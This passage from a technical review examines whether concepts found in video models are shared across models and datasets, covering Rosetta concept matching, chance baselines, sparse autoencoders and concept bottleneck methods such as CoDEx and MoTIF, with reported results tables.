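- In early layers, the models divided the clip into connected blocks of space and time, regardless of what the blocks contained.
- In middle layers, all four models had concepts that followed individual objects. The three models other than TCOW also had concepts that followed hands.
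- In deep layers, three models picked out a container before an object dropped into it, and two followed an object in the hand until its release. InternVideo was the exception, which Kowal and colleagues attribute to its training mainly on images.

Kubric contains objects but no people, which would explain why the search found no hand concept in TCOW. The importance filter could also be the reason, since the search would have missed a hand concept outside TCOW's top 15%.

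The container concepts in the self-supervised VideoMAE are more surprising, because that model trained without any labels about objects or containers. Learning to fill in hidden patches may have been enough to produce them, since a falling object is easier to reconstruct if the model represents where it will land. However, neither of the two target classes is about dropping things into containers, and Kowal and colleagues don't report how many matches of each type they found.

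The exceptions limit what the 40 four-way matches can contain. Each match includes a concept from InternVideo and one from TCOW, so none can be a container event or a hand if those models lack such concepts. The concepts shared by all four models are therefore mostly about position and objects. The concepts that most require video, such as letting go of something, appeared in only two or three of the models.

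### How much overlap would chance produce?

Much of the gap between 17.1% and 0.6% comes from selection, because Kowal and colleagues kept only matches with an overlap above 15%. The mean of those matches had to be above 15% even if every match was a coincidence. The 0.6% is the mean before selection, so it doesn't show how many combinations would pass the threshold by chance.

A match can also be quite loose. If four regions are the same size and their overlap is 17.1%, they share at most 45% of their area. Two regions of the same size pass the 15% threshold if they share just over a quarter of their area.

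Large regions overlap easily even when they are unrelated. Suppose that each concept covers a share p of the patches, chosen independently at random. The expected overlap of D concepts is then approximately

pᴰ / (1 − (1 − p)ᴰ)

For two models, the overlap expected by chance reaches 15% when each concept covers 26% of the clip. To reach the same overlap, each concept must cover 51% of the clip for three models and 62% for four. So a concept that covers most of the background could match its counterparts in all four models simply because they are all large. The importance filter may also favour such concepts, because blanking a large part of a clip is likely to reduce performance. Kowal and colleagues don't report how large the matched concepts are.

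This calculation casts the most doubt on the event concepts, because their matches involved only two or three models and could pass by chance with much less coverage than the four-way matches.

Real regions aren't random either. People who film themselves handling an object probably keep it near the middle of the frame, so any concept that covers the middle will overlap with other models' object concepts. The SLIC algorithm also makes overlap more likely because it starts from a regular grid and tends to produce compact regions. If a layer's features vary little across a clip, SLIC will return regions close to its starting grid, whichever model the layer belongs to. This could explain some of the position concepts in early layers.

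A better baseline exists for image models. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) described each of 162 models by 50 dimensions, some of which grouped pictures of animals or food, and measured how well each dimension matched its counterpart in every other model. To correct for chance, they shuffled the order of the pictures in one model, so that its value for a dog might be compared with the other model's value for a chair. On the corrected scale, 0 means no better than chance. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, well below the 0.84 that separate runs on the same model typically reached.

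An analyst could apply the same idea to video by comparing one model's regions in a clip of a falling cup with another model's regions in a clip of a rolling ball. Any overlap that remained would come from central framing, region size or SLIC's grid, rather than from the models' response to the content. The analyst could also run VTCD on untrained copies of the four models. If the early position concepts still matched, training wouldn't explain the match.

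The number of independent matches is also uncertain. Kowal and colleagues counted combinations, so one concept can appear in several. If TCOW had five similar object concepts and each of the other models had two, those 11 concepts would produce 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 combinations. *Rosetta Neurons* merged such duplicates, but Kowal and colleagues don't describe a similar step. They also don't report the total number of concepts in each model, so the share that is universal is unknown.

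### The same region can mean different things

Concepts from different models can cover exactly the same patches of a clip for different reasons. If a cup falls in the middle of the frame, one model's concept might represent cups, another's might represent anything that moves, and a third's might represent the middle of the frame.

Matched neurons have a similar problem. One concept in *Rosetta Neurons* seemed to represent a dog's tongue. But in a picture of a dog whose tongue wasn't visible, the matched neurons in a generator and a convolutional network both responded where the tongue would normally be. The neurons did match, but they may have represented the lower part of a dog's face, or the usual place for a tongue, more than the tongue itself.

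TCOW needs a starting outline, which SSv2 doesn't supply, so Kowal and colleagues marked the most noticeable object in the first frame by hand. TCOW's concepts may cover the same object as the other models' concepts partly because a person marked it. Marking a less noticeable object in the same clips would help show how much this mattered.

New clips could separate the possible meanings. A cup standing still next to a falling ball would distinguish "cup" from "moving thing", and a cup falling near the edge of the frame could rule out "middle of the frame". If the regions of all four models still overlapped in such clips, the case for a shared concept would be much stronger. The published overlaps come from the same videos that VTCD used to discover the concepts, so they don't test this.

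The importance filter ensures that every Rosetta concept matters to some degree in each model, but a concept can serve different purposes in different models. Kowal and colleagues measured importance with each model's own training loss, except for InternVideo, where they used its score for the target class. A shared object concept may help TCOW to track, the self-supervised VideoMAE to fill in missing patches and the supervised VideoMAE to recognise a dropping action. A shared concept is therefore not evidence that two action classifiers would rely on it equally for the same class.

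Without such a filter, how widely models share a concept may be unrelated to its importance. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension from a model's description and measured how much less of the similarity between pictures the description then explained. This loss was almost unrelated to how widely other models shared the dimension, with a typical correlation of 0.08. The test covered the model's overall arrangement of pictures, not its predictions, but it is a reason not to assume that shared concepts matter most.

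### Four transformers are not four architectures

The four video models differ mainly in what they were trained to do. All of them are transformers, and the two VideoMAE models also share a design and a dataset. These two may not be independent, because supervised VideoMAE training usually starts from the self-supervised weights. Matches between them are therefore the least informative in the comparison.

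Varying the training task is still worthwhile. Mahner and colleagues compared 23 image networks with the same architecture and training images but different training tasks. The type of task accounted for an estimated 60% of the variation in how many dimensions a network shared with others. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes shared more dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise.

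Architecture mattered less in their data. Among 64 networks trained to classify the same set of pictures, including 34 convolutional networks and 21 transformers, they found no significant effect of architecture. It could still matter, since the 95% interval for the variation it explains extends up to 29%. But convolutional networks made up 99 of the 162 models compared, so they should have scored higher if they shared concepts only with one another. *Rosetta Neurons* also matched individual neurons between convolutional networks and transformers.

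Whole layers correspond less neatly. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared the layers of image transformers with those of ResNets, a common type of convolutional network. The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer, and the upper half resembled the next third. The transformer's highest layers didn't resemble any ResNet layer. If video networks follow the same pattern, a 3D convolutional network could share the object concepts in a transformer's middle layers but lack the event concepts in its highest layers. This would need to be tested, because comparing whole layers can miss individual concepts that two networks share.

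No published study appears to have matched concepts between a 3D convolutional network and a video transformer. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a newer method on the features of DINOv2 and VideoMAE, but both are transformers. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one dictionary of features shared by several models, but only image models.

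VTCD would need changes for such a comparison, because a 3D convolutional network has no attention keys. An analyst would have to segment its activations instead and resize the regions from both networks to the same grid. Choosing comparable layers and settings would be harder than computing the overlaps, since two models with 100 concepts each have only 10,000 possible pairs.

### Following objects in another dataset

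Kowal and colleagues also tested whether the object concepts are useful outside SSv2. They used DAVIS'16, a dataset for video object segmentation, where the task is to outline an object in every frame. They left out TCOW because it had learned this kind of task directly. For each of the other three models, the procedure was as follows:

1. They ran VTCD on the DAVIS'16 training videos and found the concept that best matched the true outline in each one. They noted which attention heads these concepts came from.
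2. They ran VTCD on the validation videos, using only those heads.
3. For each validation video, they chose the concept that best matched the true outline in the first frame and used it to follow the object through the rest.

The tokens are coarse, so the researchers then refined the results with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a separate network that outlines an object marked with points or a box. In every frame, they gave SAM the smallest box around the concept's region and two random points near its centre. The table shows the mean overlap with the true outlines as a percentage.

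| Model | Concepts alone | Concepts with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised VideoMAE | 45.0 | 68.1 |
| Supervised VideoMAE | 43.1 | 66.6 |
| InternVideo | 45.8 | 68.0 |

An overlap of 45% means that a region the same size as the object would cover about 62% of it. This is a reasonable result for models that had never learned to outline objects. The three models scored about the same even though InternVideo lacks event concepts, so following an object doesn't seem to require them.

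The test uses labeled outlines from the training data to choose the heads and from the first frame to choose the concept. Picking the best of many concepts guarantees a fairly good fit in the first frame. The later frames are a fairer test because the chosen concept has to keep matching the object as it moves.

The selection of heads carried over to the new dataset, but a fixed set of concepts did not, since VTCD formed new groups from the DAVIS'16 videos. Kowal and colleagues also chose the heads separately for each model by how well they fit the outlines, not by whether their concepts had matched those in other models. The results therefore show that these three models contain usable information about objects in new footage, but not that the 40 four-way matches transfer.

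SAM added 22 to 24 points for every model, and it is very good at outlining objects by itself. A useful control would be to give SAM the box from the first frame and keep that box fixed throughout the video. If the score stayed close to 68%, most of the refined result would come from SAM and the central position of the objects rather than from the video models' concepts.

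## Can one learned dictionary of features serve several video models?

Rosetta matching searches for concepts in each model separately before pairing them, so it can miss a shared concept that one search split up or failed to find. An alternative is to learn a single dictionary of features for several models from the start. Researchers do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct another network's activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary.

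### From clusters to a dictionary

Suppose a layer has only two activations. A patch showing a racket gives (2, 0), a patch showing an arm gives (0, 1), and a patch showing both gives (2, 1). STCE's clustering has to put the third patch with the rackets, with the arms or in a new group. To separate combinations this way, it would need a new group for every common one. An SAE can describe the same patch as two units of a "racket" feature, (1, 0), plus one unit of an "arm" feature, (0, 1).

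VTCD's factorisation allows mixtures too, but it works with at most a few hundred tubelets per attention head, whereas an SAE learns thousands of features from millions of patches. The SAE's dictionary usually has several times as many features as the layer has activations. This is because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have activations, so a single activation often responds to several unrelated concepts.

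Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give the standard equations. For a patch with activations x, the encoder computes the amount of each feature, and the decoder adds the features back together:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, each column of W_dec is one feature of the dictionary, and the two b terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to reduce the loss

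‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total amount of features used. With λ = 0.4, rewriting a patch at (2, 0.1) exactly gives a loss of 0.4 × 2.1 = 0.84. Leaving out the faint trace of an arm gives a loss of 0.01 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.81, so training favours leaving it out. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest amounts for each patch.

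### Features that flicker

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Dokme and Vishwanath trained TopK SAEs on activations from VideoMAE and from DINOv2, an image network that they ran on each frame separately. They used 10,000 clips and a dictionary of 6,144 features for a layer of 768 activations, and kept 64 features per patch.

The SAE treats every patch as independent, so a small change between video frames can push a feature out of the top 64. A "hand pushing object" feature might appear in one frame, vanish in the next and return two frames later. Dokme and Vishwanath measured this by correlating each feature's activation in one frame with its activation in the next. On SSv2, the average correlation was 0.435 for DINOv2's raw activations and 0.277 for the SAE's features, a drop of 36%.

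Their main remedy adds a contrastive loss, which trains the SAE to give a patch similar features in consecutive frames and features that differ from those of other patches. Other versions apply the same idea to neighbouring patches within a frame. They also tried a "Matryoshka" dictionary, in which the first 20% of the features must reconstruct the activations without the rest.

The table gives results for DINOv2 on SSv2. Variance explained (R²) is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always predicting the average. Accuracy is how often a linear classifier trained on the features recognises the correct action.

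| Features | Correlation between frames | Variance explained | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.435 | – | 17.4 |
| Standard SAE | 0.277 | 0.454 | 19.1 |
| Standard SAE, smoothed afterwards | 0.280 | – | 7.1 |
| Contrastive | 0.299 | 0.320 | 20.2 |
| Contrastive, Matryoshka | 0.360 | 0.334 | 20.4 |
| Contrastive, Matryoshka, tuned for stability | 0.462 | 0.281 | 20.0 |

The contrastive SAEs' features are steadier between frames and slightly better for recognising actions, but they reconstruct the activations less well. Steadier features aren't always more faithful. The last version changes less between frames than DINOv2 itself does, so some of its stability must come from the SAE. The contrastive loss also compares features at the same position in consecutive frames, which discourages them from changing when an object moves away or a hand lets go. This may make it harder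 to learn the concepts that require video.

The benefits depended on the backbone and the dataset. For VideoMAE on SSv2, accuracy rose from 29.2% with raw activations to 32.4% with SAE features, but the contrastive loss made almost no difference. For DINOv2 on Kinetics-400, accuracy fell from 33.3% to 28.3% with the standard SAE and to 30.5% with the contrastive one. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute the remaining gap to camera movement, which shifts objects to new positions between frames. Camera movement can't explain why the standard SAE did worst, since that SAE doesn't compare frames.

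Another possible cause is that 64 features are too few for a busy Kinetics scene. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found in *Prisma* that good SAEs for CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, used about 500 features per patch.

Dokme and Vishwanath also found that a common interpretability score, the similarity among the clips that most activate a feature, can mislead when used to compare backbones. When they measured similarity with each backbone's own activations, the score was about 0.97 for VideoMAE and 0.32 to 0.37 for DINOv2. When they used CLIP instead, every SAE on both backbones scored about 0.68. The original gap is therefore weak evidence about which backbone has clearer concepts. The equal CLIP scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how similar randomly chosen clips are under CLIP.

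### Has anyone reused a dictionary on other videos?

Dokme and Vishwanath applied their training method to a second dataset, but their main results include no test of a dictionary on a dataset or backbone it wasn't trained on. DINOv2 and VideoMAE both have 768 activations per patch, so a dictionary trained on one would run on the other without an error. But the output would be meaningless, for the same reason that a concept vector can't be moved between networks.

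A fairer test would keep the same backbone and apply the dictionary to another dataset, which would need no new training. A researcher could run the SSv2 dictionary on VideoMAE's activations for Kinetics clips, then check how much of the variance in those activations it explains and whether its features still respond to the same things.

A dictionary will probably work less well on data unlike its training data. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that the best possible dictionary for a dataset must meet. Real SAEs met them on their own training data but failed increasingly often on more distant datasets. One condition is that no feature is active only when another feature is. If every racket in the training clips is on a court, separate "racket" and "court" features would break this condition. The SAE may instead learn "court with racket"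 and "court without racket", neither of which suits a racket in a shop.

Li and colleagues came closest to such a test. They trained an SAE on each video transformer's SSv2 activations and used their artificial ball videos to identify the features that depend on motion. The dictionaries could therefore be used on clips very different from those in SSv2. But a feature that follows a moving ball may not be necessary for recognising actions, since erasing such features had mixed effects on SSv2 classification.

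### One code for several image models

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues took on the problem of different backbones in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them share one numbered list of 6,144 features. A training step works as follows:

1. Pick one model at random and take its activations for a batch of images.
2. Encode them as amounts of the shared features.
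3. Use every model's decoder to reconstruct that model's activations for the same images from these amounts.
4. Add up the errors and update the chosen model's encoder and decoder.

If the chosen model is i, the loss is

L = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − Eᵢ(Aᵢ)Dⱼ‖

where Aⱼ is the activations of model j, Eᵢ is the encoder of model i and Dⱼ is the decoder of model j. Feature 12 can reduce the error for every model only if it stands for something that all of them represent.

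Thasarathan and colleagues trained the SAE on activations from three image transformers processing ImageNet photographs. The transformers were DINOv2, SigLIP (trained to match images with text) and a ViT trained to classify images. The SAE could use any one model's activations to partly reconstruct those of the other two. The researchers then used two measures of how widely the models share each feature.

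The first measure, firing entropy, compares how often a feature is active in each model:

H = −(1/log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here M is the number of models and pᵢ is the share of the feature's activations that occur in model i. With three models, H is 1 if the feature is active equally often in all of them, 0.63 if it is split evenly between two, and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 features had an H close to 1, and a second group peaked at about 0.6. Few had an H near 0, and some of these, found only in DINOv2, responded to converging perspective lines or tilted scenes.

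A feature can have high entropy even if it responds to different things in each model. If it were active on 100 patches in every model, but never the same patches, its entropy would still be 1. The second measure, co-firing, accounts for this by measuring the proportion of a model's activations of a feature that coincide with activations in all the other models. This proportion was above a half for roughly the 100 most important features, but lower overall, at 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP.

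Features that often co-fired also contributed more to reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63. Part of this correlation is probably automatic, because a feature that is active on more patches has more chances to co-fire and a higher average activation, and its contribution depends on that average. Thasarathan and colleagues also didn't measure the features' effect on any classifier's output, so the correlation doesn't show that shared features matter most for predictions.

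They also checked what share of the universal features appeared in an ordinary SAE trained on just one of the models, and found 38% for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. They conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that training the same SAE twice on the same model and data can give different features. Comparing two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model would show how much of the mismatch comes from this instability.

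Later methods link the models more closely. *SPARC* (2025) makes all the models activate the same features for a given input. This makes the features more consistent, but shared activation is no longer evidence that the models agree, because the method guarantees it.

Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that universal SAEs share only the numbering of the features, since each model still has its own decoder. Their method learns one dictionary for all the models plus a private one for each. With DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, the shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. When they reused the shared dictionary on CLIP, which it was not trained on, it explained about 50%.

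The CLIP result is the best evidence so far that a dictionary can serve a new backbone, but it covers only images and doesn't prove that the concepts carried over. In a control by Dokme and Vishwanath, a dictionary of fixed random features explained 58% of the variance in video activations averaged over each clip, because the encoder could learn to use whatever features it was given. That figure isn't directly comparable to the CLIP percentage, but a random dictionary would be a useful control for CLIP too.

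### What a video version would need

No one appears to have trained a universal SAE on video models. The method needs activations from every model for the same piece of input, and video models divide clips differently. In the study by Dokme and Vishwanath, DINOv2 had 256 patches in each of 16 frames, while VideoMAE had 196 patches in each of eight time steps. A researcher would have to resample the activations of both models, and those of any 3D convolutional network, to a common grid in space and time.

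The choice of models also affects which concepts a shared dictionary can contain. DINOv2 processes one frame at a time, so its activations for a frame cannot show whether a ball is rising or falling. If DINOv2 were included, the SAE could not reconstruct VideoMAE's motion features from DINOv2's activations, and training would favour concepts visible in a still frame. A dictionary of shared events should therefore be trained only on models that process several frames together. Training would also need to reduce the flickering, preferably in a way that still allows a feature to change when an event happens.

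Prisma, an open-source toolkit from Joseph and colleagues, gives access to the activations of more than 75 transformers, including the video models ViViT and V-JEPA. It can train SAEs and crosscoders, a related method for tracking features across layers or models. However, the ready-made SAEs that Joseph and colleagues describe in detail are for CLIP and DINO and were trained on ImageNet, so anyone studying video would have to train their own.

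### Are the features really concepts?

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing anything a person would recognise. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested this on images, using three types of SAE, three backbones and three datasets. For each feature, a language model inferred a concept from captions of image patches and the feature's activations, then used that concept to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

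All 27 combinations explained at least 89% of the variance, but their average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Scores also depended on the dataset. One type of SAE on DINOv2 scored 0.35 on photographs of birds and 0.20 on a collection of varied objects. Some of the low scores may be due to vague captions, and the check against human judgement covered only two features and 16 people. Still, other common measures of interpretability didn't agree with this score or with one another, so a good result on any one of them is weak evidence of interpretability.

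A narrow dataset can also limit the dictionary. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), larger dictionaries kept improving reconstruction of new images from COCO, a varied collection of everyday scenes, but not of new images from a dataset of birds. This suggests that the larger dictionaries overfit the bird data.

A more basic objection is that random features often do almost as well as learned ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose features or activation patterns were partly fixed at random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.69 for detecting known concepts, against 0.72. In an artificial test where the true features were known, three of four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of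 them while explaining about 71% of the variance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs can also get similar scores on trained and untrained networks.

The video study by Dokme and Vishwanath has a similar result. Accuracy for recognising actions was 19.6% with a random dictionary and 19.7% with the learned one. They point out that the learned dictionary reconstructs activations much better, explaining 91% of the variance compared with 58% for the random one. This shows that it has learned something about the activations, but not that its features are recognisable concepts.

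Stevens and colleagues offer a stronger reply by changing a feature and observing the effect. They suppress the feature in the SAE's output, add back what the SAE failed to reconstruct, and pass the result to the rest of the system. Suppressing features for a bird's markings changed the predicted species in the expected way, and suppressing "sand" or "grass" removed that label from a scene while leaving the other labels in place. This test can reveal that an interpretation is false even when it looks convincing in a few chosen pictures.

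But random features can also pass some editing tests. Korznikov and colleagues' random versions scored 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAEs. So a successful edit is good evidence for a concept only if the same edit works less well with a random dictionary.

For video, Dokme and Vishwanath removed the ten features that their action classifier weighted most heavily. With the contrastive SAE, accuracy fell from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random features did not lower it. Removing the top 100 lowered it less, to 16.1%, which they attribute to interactions between features that count for and against an action. They had trained this classifier on the SAE's features, so the test doesn't show what VideoMAE or any other video classifier relies on. The ten random features also came from the same learned dictionary. Removing the ten most heavily weighted features of their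 random dictionary would show whether the large drop depends on learned concepts.

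## Can a vocabulary of text concepts be carried to another video dataset?

A sparse autoencoder's features come without names, so someone has to work out what each one means. With a concept bottleneck model, the designer first chooses a vocabulary, such as "racket", "tennis ball" and "shuttlecock", and builds the classifier around it. A vocabulary ought to be easier to move than a concept vector, because words aren't tied to the coordinates of one network's layer.

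### From concept scores to a class

*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023), which applies the idea to automated driving, writes the model as

ŷ = f(g(x))

The input is x, g turns it into a list of concept scores, and f turns the scores into the prediction ŷ. In driving, a concept might be "clear skies" and the prediction a distance of 40 metres. In action recognition, f is often a weighted sum of the concept scores, computed separately for each class.

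Suppose a clip scores 0.9 for "racket", 0.6 for "tennis ball" and 0.1 for "shuttlecock", and f has these weights:

| Class | Racket | Tennis ball | Shuttlecock | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing tennis | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.9 + 1.8 + 0 = 2.7 |
| Playing badminton | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.9 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.2 |

The model predicts tennis mostly because of the ball. The racket adds 0.9 to both the tennis and badminton scores, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Setting the ball's score to zero lowers the tennis score to 0.9 and changes the prediction to badminton.

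A researcher who moves this model to a dataset with different classes has to fit a new f but can keep the vocabulary. If g is a network that matches video with text, it will return a score for any phrase on any clip, so getting scores for the old vocabulary doesn't show that they still measure the concepts they are named after, or that the same concepts still determine the class.

### Vocabularies from people's explanations

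One way to get a vocabulary is to ask people why a clip deserves its label. Jeyakumar, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification*, did this for 2,000 baseball clips in five classes (strike, ball, foul, out and in play) and 2,020 general clips in ten categories, such as cooking and music. Their method, CoDEx, turns the written explanations into concepts in six steps:

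1. Cleaning removes explanations of corrupted or unlabelled videos.
2. Extraction uses a grammar parser to cut sentences into short fragments, such as "the batter hit the ball".
3. Completion searches all the explanations for each fragment, in case the parser missed it somewhere.
4. Grouping clusters fragments that mean the same thing and drops rare ones.
5. Pruning adds concepts one at a time, always choosing the one that gives the most extra information about the label. It stops when the chosen concepts carry 90% of the information in the full list.
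6. Vectorisation gives each video a list of ones and zeros that records which concepts its explanation mentions.

The baseball explanations yielded 1,885 fragments, which were grouped into 225 concepts and then pruned to 78. The general clips yielded 1,678 fragments, which were grouped into 104 concepts and pruned to 62.

Jeyakumar and colleagues then trained networks to predict the concepts from the video and the class from the concepts. Accuracy was 68.4% on baseball and 61.7% on the general clips, the same as for networks without a concept bottleneck. When they used single words instead of fragments as concepts, accuracy fell to 63.5% and 58.0%. Online participants also preferred the CoDEx concepts as explanations to single words and random concepts.

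A classifier given only the concepts people had mentioned did even better, at 75.7% and 65.2%. Jeyakumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the concepts are meaningful. But people wrote the explanations to justify a label, so their wording may contain hints about that label.

Two of the steps tie the vocabulary to its dataset. Grouping measures the distance between two fragments as

d = d_text + λ d_label

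where d_text is the difference in wording, d_label is the difference in the classes they go with, and λ sets the balance. The second term is necessary because "the ball passed inside the strike zone" and "the ball passed outside the strike zone" are almost identical as text. Pruning also depends on the labels, since it keeps whatever best predicts them. With other classes, the same explanations would produce another vocabulary.

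Jeyakumar and colleagues argue that CoDEx generalises because a researcher in any field can ask, "why does this video have this label?" That argument is about the method, but they built a separate vocabulary for each dataset and didn't try either vocabulary on the other dataset.

### Following each concept through a video

Collecting explanations from hundreds of people is slow, so later researchers let models propose the concepts. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Concepts in Motion*, use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and can describe what the pictures show. Their method, MoTIF, works like this:

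1. It divides each video into windows, usually of 16 frames.
2. The vision-language model Qwen 3 receives windows from some of the training videos, together with the class label, and lists objects and actions. In a 2026 workshop version, Knab and colleagues specify up to five videos per class. They merge the lists and remove near-duplicates.
3. A backbone that matches pictures or video with text converts every window and every concept into an embedding. The cosine similarity between the two embeddings is the concept's score in that window.
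4. An attention layer recomputes each score from the scores of the same concept in all the windows. "Racket" in one window can draw on "racket" in another, but not on "ball".
5. A weighted sum of the concept scores gives every window a score for each class.
6. MoTIF pools the windows into one score per class.

The pooling formula is

L = τ log Σₜ exp(ℓₜ/τ)

where ℓₜ is the class score in window t and τ controls how strongly the highest window dominates. With τ = 1, three windows that score 1, 5 and 2 give L = 5.07, barely more than the highest of them. One decisive moment can therefore settle the class, and MoTIF can report which concepts contributed to it and when.

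The table shows accuracy in per cent. Perception Encoder is a newer backbone that learned from videos with text, whereas CLIP learned from single images. The "averaged" row uses the same type of concepts but averages over the windows before classifying. VideoMAE V2 is a black-box video transformer.

| Model | Breakfast | HMDB51 | UCF101 | SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoTIF, CLIP (convolutional) | 55.1 | 66.2 | 86.7 | 20.0 |
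| MoTIF, CLIP (small transformer) | 52.7 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 20.7 |
| MoTIF, CLIP (large transformer) | 71.0 | 76.1 | 94.8 | 25.8 |
| MoTIF, Perception Encoder L | 83.2 | 81.8 | 97.0 | 37.3 |
| MoTIF, Perception Encoder G | 87.5 | 83.0 | 98.0 | 40.4 |
| MoTIF-ST, Perception Encoder G | 87.3 | 82.1 | 98.4 | 41.9 |
| Averaged, Perception Encoder G | 75.8 | 77.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 |
| VideoMAE V2 | – | 88.1 | 99.6 | 76.8 |

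MoTIF works with both convolutional and transformer backbones, but its accuracy depends heavily on the backbone. On UCF101, the best version comes close to the black-box model, and averaging over the windows lowers accuracy only slightly. On SSv2, where recognizing the object isn't enough to determine the label, the best version is 35 points below the black-box model.

Part of that gap comes from the use of backbones that were not trained on SSv2, rather than from the use of concepts. After Knab and colleagues adapted one of the backbones in the table, Perception Encoder L, to the dataset, MoTIF's accuracy rose from 37.3% to 44.8%. This is the highest SSv2 accuracy they report for MoTIF, but it is still far below 76.8%.

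The kind of concept that helps also varies with the dataset. With Perception Encoder L, action concepts alone beat object concepts alone by 2.6 points on SSv2, but by only 0.2 on UCF101. A list of objects that works well on UCF101 might therefore be a poor choice for SSv2.

MoTIF-ST, the variant with the best results on UCF101 and SSv2, lets concepts influence one another. When Knab and colleagues slightly changed one concept's score, the others moved by an average of 6.8% of that change in MoTIF-ST, compared with 0.1% in standard MoTIF. Letting concepts mix without restriction can add up to 10 points on SSv2, but it damages the explanations. For example, the top concepts for a clip of someone shooting a bow became "frown" and "face".

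### Removing concepts and shuffling windows

To test whether MoTIF relies on the concepts it reports, Knab and colleagues set some concept scores to zero throughout a video. For the convolutional CLIP backbone, the table shows the percentage of predictions that stayed the same.

| Concepts removed | Breakfast, most influential | Breakfast, random | HMDB51, most influential | HMDB51, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
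| 1 | 49.6 | 97.2 | 60.3 | 97.5 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 90.9 | 14.2 | 92.6 |

These gaps are far larger than those in STCE's removal test on 3D convolutional networks, but the comparison isn't fair. A bottleneck computes its prediction from the concept scores, so removing the largest contributions to a class necessarily lowers that class's score. Most of the several hundred concepts also contribute almost nothing to a given clip, so random removal is a weak control. A stronger control would remove random concepts from among those active in the clip.

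The test shows that a few scores determine most predictions, but it can't show that the score for "bow" measures the presence of a bow. In one UCF101 clip, MoTIF misclassified putting on lipstick as shaving, partly because "barber chair" scored highly when the person was just sitting down. Setting that score to zero corrected the prediction. Knab and colleagues corrected about 80% of a sample of errors on Breakfast and HMDB51 by editing up to four concepts by hand. They chose only errors where the right class was among the top five, and making such edits requires knowing that the prediction is wrong.

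They also shuffled the windows of the test videos, using Perception Encoder L and a smaller vocabulary:

| Test videos | Accuracy in order (%) | Accuracy shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences | 87.0 | 21.1 |
| Breakfast | 87.3 | 85.2–86.6 |
| HMDB51 | 79.9 | 77.1–78.5 |
| UCF101 | 94.7 | 94.5–94.6 |
| SSv2 | 30.0 | 26.9–27.4 |

The artificial sequences belong to five classes that differ only in order, such as rising or falling values, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. MoTIF can clearly use order when nothing else is available, but it hardly does so on real videos, even on SSv2. Shuffling whole windows leaves the frames inside each window in order, and Perception Encoder combines several frames from a window. The shuffle therefore preserves short movements and tests only the order of longer stages.

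Explanations also change more over time in some datasets than in others. Knab and colleagues compared the top four concepts in each window with the top four for the whole video. The average overlap was 0.92 on UCF101, so a single list of concepts would be enough for most of its clips. The overlap was only 0.67 on Breakfast, where a person may cut bread in one window and spread butter in another.

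### A new vocabulary for every dataset

MoTIF ran on all four datasets, but with a new vocabulary each time. After near-duplicates were removed, the vocabularies contained 186–366 concepts for Breakfast, 481–1,217 for HMDB51, 729–2,075 for UCF101 and 1,748–2,325 for SSv2, depending on the backbone and the training videos. Knab and colleagues state that they didn't test whether a vocabulary from one domain transfers to another. Their results are therefore good evidence that the method can be used on different datasets, but they don't show whether the same concepts can be.

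The smaller vocabularies give some hints. GPT-5 generated them from the dataset's name, without seeing any videos. With Perception Encoder L, the GPT-5 list did about as well as the Qwen list on Breakfast (83.6% against 83.2%) and slightly worse on HMDB51 (79.6% against 81.8%) and UCF101 (95.4% against 97.0%). On SSv2 the drop was larger, from 37.3% to 30.0%. So a vocabulary doesn't have to come from the videos to be useful. But GPT-5 may well know the classes of these public datasets, and its lists were also shorter.

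About a third of the 150 words on the HMDB51 list also appear on the UCF101 list. "Racket" is on both, even though HMDB51 has no tennis class. This overlap shows only that both models could use the shared words.

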